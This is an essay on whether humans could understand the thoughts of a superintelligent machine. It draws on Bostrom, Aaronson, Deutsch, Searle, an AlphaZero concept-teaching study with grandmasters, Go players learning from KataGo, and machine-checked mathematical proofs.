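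Urban also concluded that nobody can know what a superintelligence will do, but that doesn't follow even if its thoughts are beyond us. A beginner can't predict Magnus Carlsen's moves but can confidently predict that Carlsen will win.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his book, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
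- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks that people can divide into parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, though it need not be faster or better at the tasks they can do.

A superintelligence would be to humans as humans are to chimps only if it were a quality superintelligence, meaning one that thinks better and not just faster. Urban argued that a chimp whose brain ran thousands of times faster still couldn't use a set of tools to assemble an intricate model, even with ten years to try. He attributed the difference between chimps and humans to parts of the human brain that support complex language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning. A machine that thought like a person but a million times faster could do a decade's work in about five minutes, but people could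 still understand its notes afterwards.

Bostrom adds that the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is especially good at, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. A very fast mind, for instance, could spend what felt to it like centuries designing a better one. This suggests another difference between us and chimps, since people may be able to build a quality superintelligence, while no chimp ever tried to design a human. But building a mind doesn't guarantee understanding it. Engineers choose a neural network's data and training method, yet they can't tell how it will answer a question just by looking at its billions of parameters.

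### The universality objection

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that superintelligent machines were possible, though in 2008 he guessed that human-level AI was centuries or millennia away. In *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008), he wrote that he had trouble believing superintelligent machines would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs, for a reason that came from the theory of computation.

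A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. If it has 100 states, it can't reliably check whether every opening bracket in a text has a closing partner, because it can't keep count of more than 99 open brackets. A Turing machine also has an unlimited tape to write on, so it can count as high as it needs to. Aaronson argued that we shouldn't expect to find machines as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata, because all machines above a certain threshold can simulate one another and differ only in how long they take.

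A person with a pencil and enough paper is above that threshold, as LeCun accepted in his argument with Hassabis. Aaronson concluded that if machines thought ten thousand times faster than we do, we could still understand history by playing it "in extreme slow motion". At that rate, an hour of the machine's thinking would take a person 10,000 hours to follow, or about five years of full-time work.

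The physicist David Deutsch makes a broader claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A forum post, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, quotes the main passages. Deutsch was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimp's. Deutsch considers two ways in which our brains might fall short:

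- If they lack speed or memory, computers can make up for it, as pencil and paper have for centuries.
- If no such aid could help, then Rees is saying that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

He concludes that people can understand anything that can be understood. He also guesses that every true AI would be a person in the same sense, a "general-purpose explainer".

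The second branch of this argument is weak. Quantum theory is beyond chimps without being supernatural, and a theory could likewise be beyond us but clear to some other mind. Deutsch can reply that humans, unlike chimps, have crossed a threshold above which nothing explicable is out of reach. But his argument then depends on there being only one such threshold. Computer scientists can prove that a single Turing machine can simulate all others, but nobody has a comparable proof about explanation.

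People are also badly placed to test the claim on themselves because, as a reader of the forum post pointed out, an idea no human could think of would never occur to anyone. We might still notice that something was missing. If a machine kept making correct predictions about some part of nature, and no one could learn from it why they were correct, that would count against Deutsch.

### Computing without understanding

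Aaronson's argument has a firmer basis, but it is about carrying out a calculation, which someone can do without understanding it. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token, or piece of text, needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions per token. A person could do any one of them on paper. At ten seconds each, for eight hours every day, the calculation for one token would take about 190,000 years, or nearly 4,000 working lives of fifty years.

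The last of these clerks might write down the word "the". None of them would know why, and they could have done all the work without knowing that the numbers had anything to do with language. The philosopher John Searle described a similar case in 1980, in which a man who understands no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Some philosophers reply that the man and his rules together understand Chinese. Even if those philosophers are right, the man himself still doesn't understand it, and Urban's argument was about whether people would understand.

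People can also understand something about a result without computing it. For example, anyone who knows that an odd number times an odd number is odd can see that 7 multiplied by itself a million times must be odd.

In the same forum discussion, a defender of Deutsch objected that Deutsch doesn't equate understanding with computation. If he did, he wouldn't need a separate idea of a universal explainer. That is a fair reading, and it means the clerks aren't a counterexample to his view. But then he can't use the theorems about Turing machines to show that people can understand everything.

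Aaronson's five years is a worst case, because following a finished explanation usually takes much less time than finding it. Einstein needed about eight years to develop general relativity, but a physics student can learn the basics in a few months. If a machine thought for an hour and reached an idea with a short explanation, a person might be able to follow it in an afternoon.

In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson later described a superintelligence as something that surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person, in understanding and insight and not just in memory or speed. This allows for a real difference in quality, but a much less alarming one than that between people and chimps. Other mathematicians could learn von Neumann's theorems after he had proved them, though most would never have found them.

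The psychologist Steven Pinker compared the idea of a mind above the human level to Superman's powers. Anyone can imagine a being that can fly and see through walls, but no single physiology would give it both abilities. This is a reason to doubt that one quality would put a machine ahead of us at everything. But a machine that was only good at physics might still have ideas about physics that we couldn't follow.

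### When a difference of degree acts like a difference in kind

Whether people could follow a superior mind depends partly on how short its explanations could be. Thirty switches controlling a light have more than a billion possible settings. If the light is on when an odd number of switches are up and off otherwise, one sentence explains every setting. If coin tosses decided the result for each setting, there would be no rule to understand, and even a superintelligence could only memorise the list.

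The difficult cases are in between. Suppose the shortest explanation of some disease fills 10,000 pages, and each page makes sense only in light of all the others. A machine that could take in the whole explanation at once might use it as easily as we use the rule about odd numbers. A person could check any page but might never grasp how they fit together. Having the pages on paper doesn't fully solve this problem, because people can think about only a few unfamiliar facts at a time. Chunking gets around this limit only if the subject divides into groups of facts that people can learn to treat as single units.

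Another participant in the discussion of Deutsch said that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, so no computation was strictly beyond him. But he would not have known why he was doing it, and if he had forgotten a rule he couldn't have worked it out again. He thought that a version of himself with a gradually enlarged brain might come to understand anything, but that it couldn't explain everything to him as he is now.

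In a contest, it may not matter whether the difference is one of degree or kind. If a machine can make a plan in a second and its opponent needs a month to understand it, the opponent can't respond in time. Aaronson's slow motion would only help people study the plan afterward. Even if he and Deutsch are right about what people can understand, people could still lose every contest that mattered.

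### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess provides some evidence about whether people can learn from a much stronger system. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that were new to human players and teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero was a good choice because it wasn't trained on human games.

When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. At each position, the activity inside its neural network is a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights, *v*, that gave a higher total along the continuation AlphaZero preferred than along the ones it rejected:

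minimise the sum of the sizes of the weights in *v*, subject to *v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected) at each step

Keeping the sum small makes most of the weights zero, so each *v* depends on only a few features of the network's activity. Schut and colleagues called each *v* a concept. They discarded concepts that seemed to appear in human games too, and any that didn't help another AI learn to choose AlphaZero's moves. They then picked positions that illustrated the remaining concepts and used them as puzzles.

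Four grandmasters took part, three rated between 2,700 and 2,800 and one between 2,600 and 2,700. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The paper reports percentages, from which we can work out how many puzzles each player solved.

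| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the natural square. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences. In one continuation, that weakness lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained what was wrong with the pawn's new position. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the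 lesson, and solved two of the four new ones afterwards.

The scores are weak evidence. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle, and the later puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group took both tests without the lesson, so practice could also explain some of the gain. But the players may have learned more than the scores show, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. In the journal version of the work, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) called the human study small and preliminary, and described it as a proof of concept.

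The players' comments are better evidence than their scores. They found some of the moves unnatural, but could explain what the moves were for after seeing the analysis, which is very different from a chimp looking at a skyscraper. However, Schut and colleagues had selected concepts for being easy to teach, at least to another AI. Their study shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it doesn't measure how many are beyond them.

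### What Go players have learned

Professional Go players have had about ten years to learn from programs that are better than they are. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat the program KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Lantz, in *Go Lives*, interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse, who said the handicap was worth about 18 points and that professionals with the same advantage usually lose around nine in ten casual games against another strong program. Shin won his last game by 11.5 points. However, KataGo was weaker than it could have been, because the organisers had turned down some of the features it uses in handicap games.

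In the second game, Shin played a long and notoriously complicated opening without a mistake. Morse said Shin had memorised the right moves from KataGo beforehand. Shin had therefore learned from the stronger player and used the knowledge against it, although memorising moves isn't the same as understanding them.

Morse thought that Shin was better than KataGo at reading ahead, or working out sequences of moves, but that KataGo was much better at judging the resulting positions. Shin might foresee two very different outcomes that both left him several points ahead, and have no reliable way to tell which was better. If Morse is right, KataGo's advantage comes more from its neural network than from the speed that Aaronson had in mind. The network combines information from the whole board into an estimate of who is winning, without giving reasons that a player could study.

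In Michelle Kim's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026), a top player says AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". The player describes learning from it as developing a gut feeling more than reasoning through each move. Another person quoted in the article says top players haven't yet worked out the general principles behind AI's moves.

This doesn't fit Urban's picture or Deutsch's very well. The players have learned from AI, whereas chimps can't learn our skills, but much of what the players have learned is intuition they can't explain. People often learn from each other this way too. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why, and students can pick this up by working alongside the doctor. Go may also have no general principles short enough for anyone, even a superintelligence, to state.

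### Proofs that nobody can read

In mathematics, people can be confident that a result is true without understanding why. They can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a fairly small program then checks that every step follows from the earlier ones. AI systems can write such proofs too. AlphaProof wrote its solutions to the 2024 olympiad problems in Lean. Mathematicians can trust the result without following the proof, but they need to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

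An extreme example is a proof that a conventional search program produced in 2016. It concerns sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where *a*² + *b*² = *c*². Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek wanted to know whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue so that no such set was all one colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof took up 200 terabytes, and someone reading one character a second without stopping would need more than six million years to finish it. A computer can check the proof, but going through its many cases gives a person little idea why the limit is 7,825.

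Mathematicians usually want to understand why a theorem is true as well as know that it is. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy reflected a continuing desire for a proof people could understand, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. An idea that explains one theorem can often help to prove another, which a long list of checked cases may not do.

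A proof that people can't follow isn't necessarily the work of a superior mind. The language models that wrote paragraphs of algebra at the 2025 olympiad probably did so because they lacked spatial intuition. If mathematicians couldn't follow an AI's proof, they would have to check whether a shorter one existed before taking the original proof as evidence that the AI could think thoughts they couldn't.

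Checking also works only for claims that someone can state exactly. No program can check a plan for running a country the way Lean checks a proof. If a superintelligence proposed a plan that nobody could understand, people would have to judge it by the machine's record or wait for the results.
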